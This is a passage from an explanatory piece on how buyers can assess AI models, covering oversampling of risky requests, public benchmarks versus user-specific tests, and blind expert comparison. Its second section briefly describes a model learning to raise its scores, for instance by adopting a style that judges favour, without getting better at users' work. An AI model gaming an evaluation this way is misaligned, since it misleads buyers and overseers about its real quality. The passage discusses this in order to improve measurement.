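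Testing risky requests more often than they occur can help if the assessor corrects for it afterwards. Suppose all the serious failures occur in the 5% of requests that involve legal deadlines, and the model fails 2% of those. The overall rate is then 0.1%, and a random sample of 1,000 requests would contain one serious failure on average. A sample of 1,000 deadline requests would contain about 20, and multiplying their 2% failure rate by 5% gives the overall 0.1%. This works only if the assessor knows which requests are risky, because a test of only deadline requests would miss any serious failure in the other 95%.

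### Optimising to the measure, and the case for a public score

Once a measurement affects sales, companies will try to raise their scores on it. That does harm if the model learns to get higher scores without getting better at users' work. Drawing new requests for each assessment makes memorised answers less useful, but a model can still learn a style that experts or an AI judge tend to favour. The assessor should therefore also check some answers against later results, such as whether the code still worked a month afterwards.

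A stronger objection is that user-specific measurements are hard to compare. If every buyer uses different requests and experts, nobody can tell whether a rate of 4% in one office is better than 6% in another. A public benchmark gives every model the same tasks, spreads the cost over all its readers, and can cover models that a buyer has never tried. *CodeReviewBench* has the same advantage in its expert-marked part, where every tool reviews the same code. But its records of actual use cover only one tool per project, so they can't be used to compare tools directly.

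Public benchmark scores help predict a model's average accuracy, but they are a weak guide to whether its next answer will be right. Across 106 models, Fradkin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between an index of benchmark scores and the average accuracy of answers to Arena users' requests, as judged by an AI model. But differences between models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy between individual answers.

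A buyer can use both kinds of evidence. Public scores can narrow the choice to a few models. The buyer can then send each one the same random sample of requests and have the same experts judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The comparison is fair even if these experts are stricter than another buyer's, because every model gets the same requests and is judged by the same standard.
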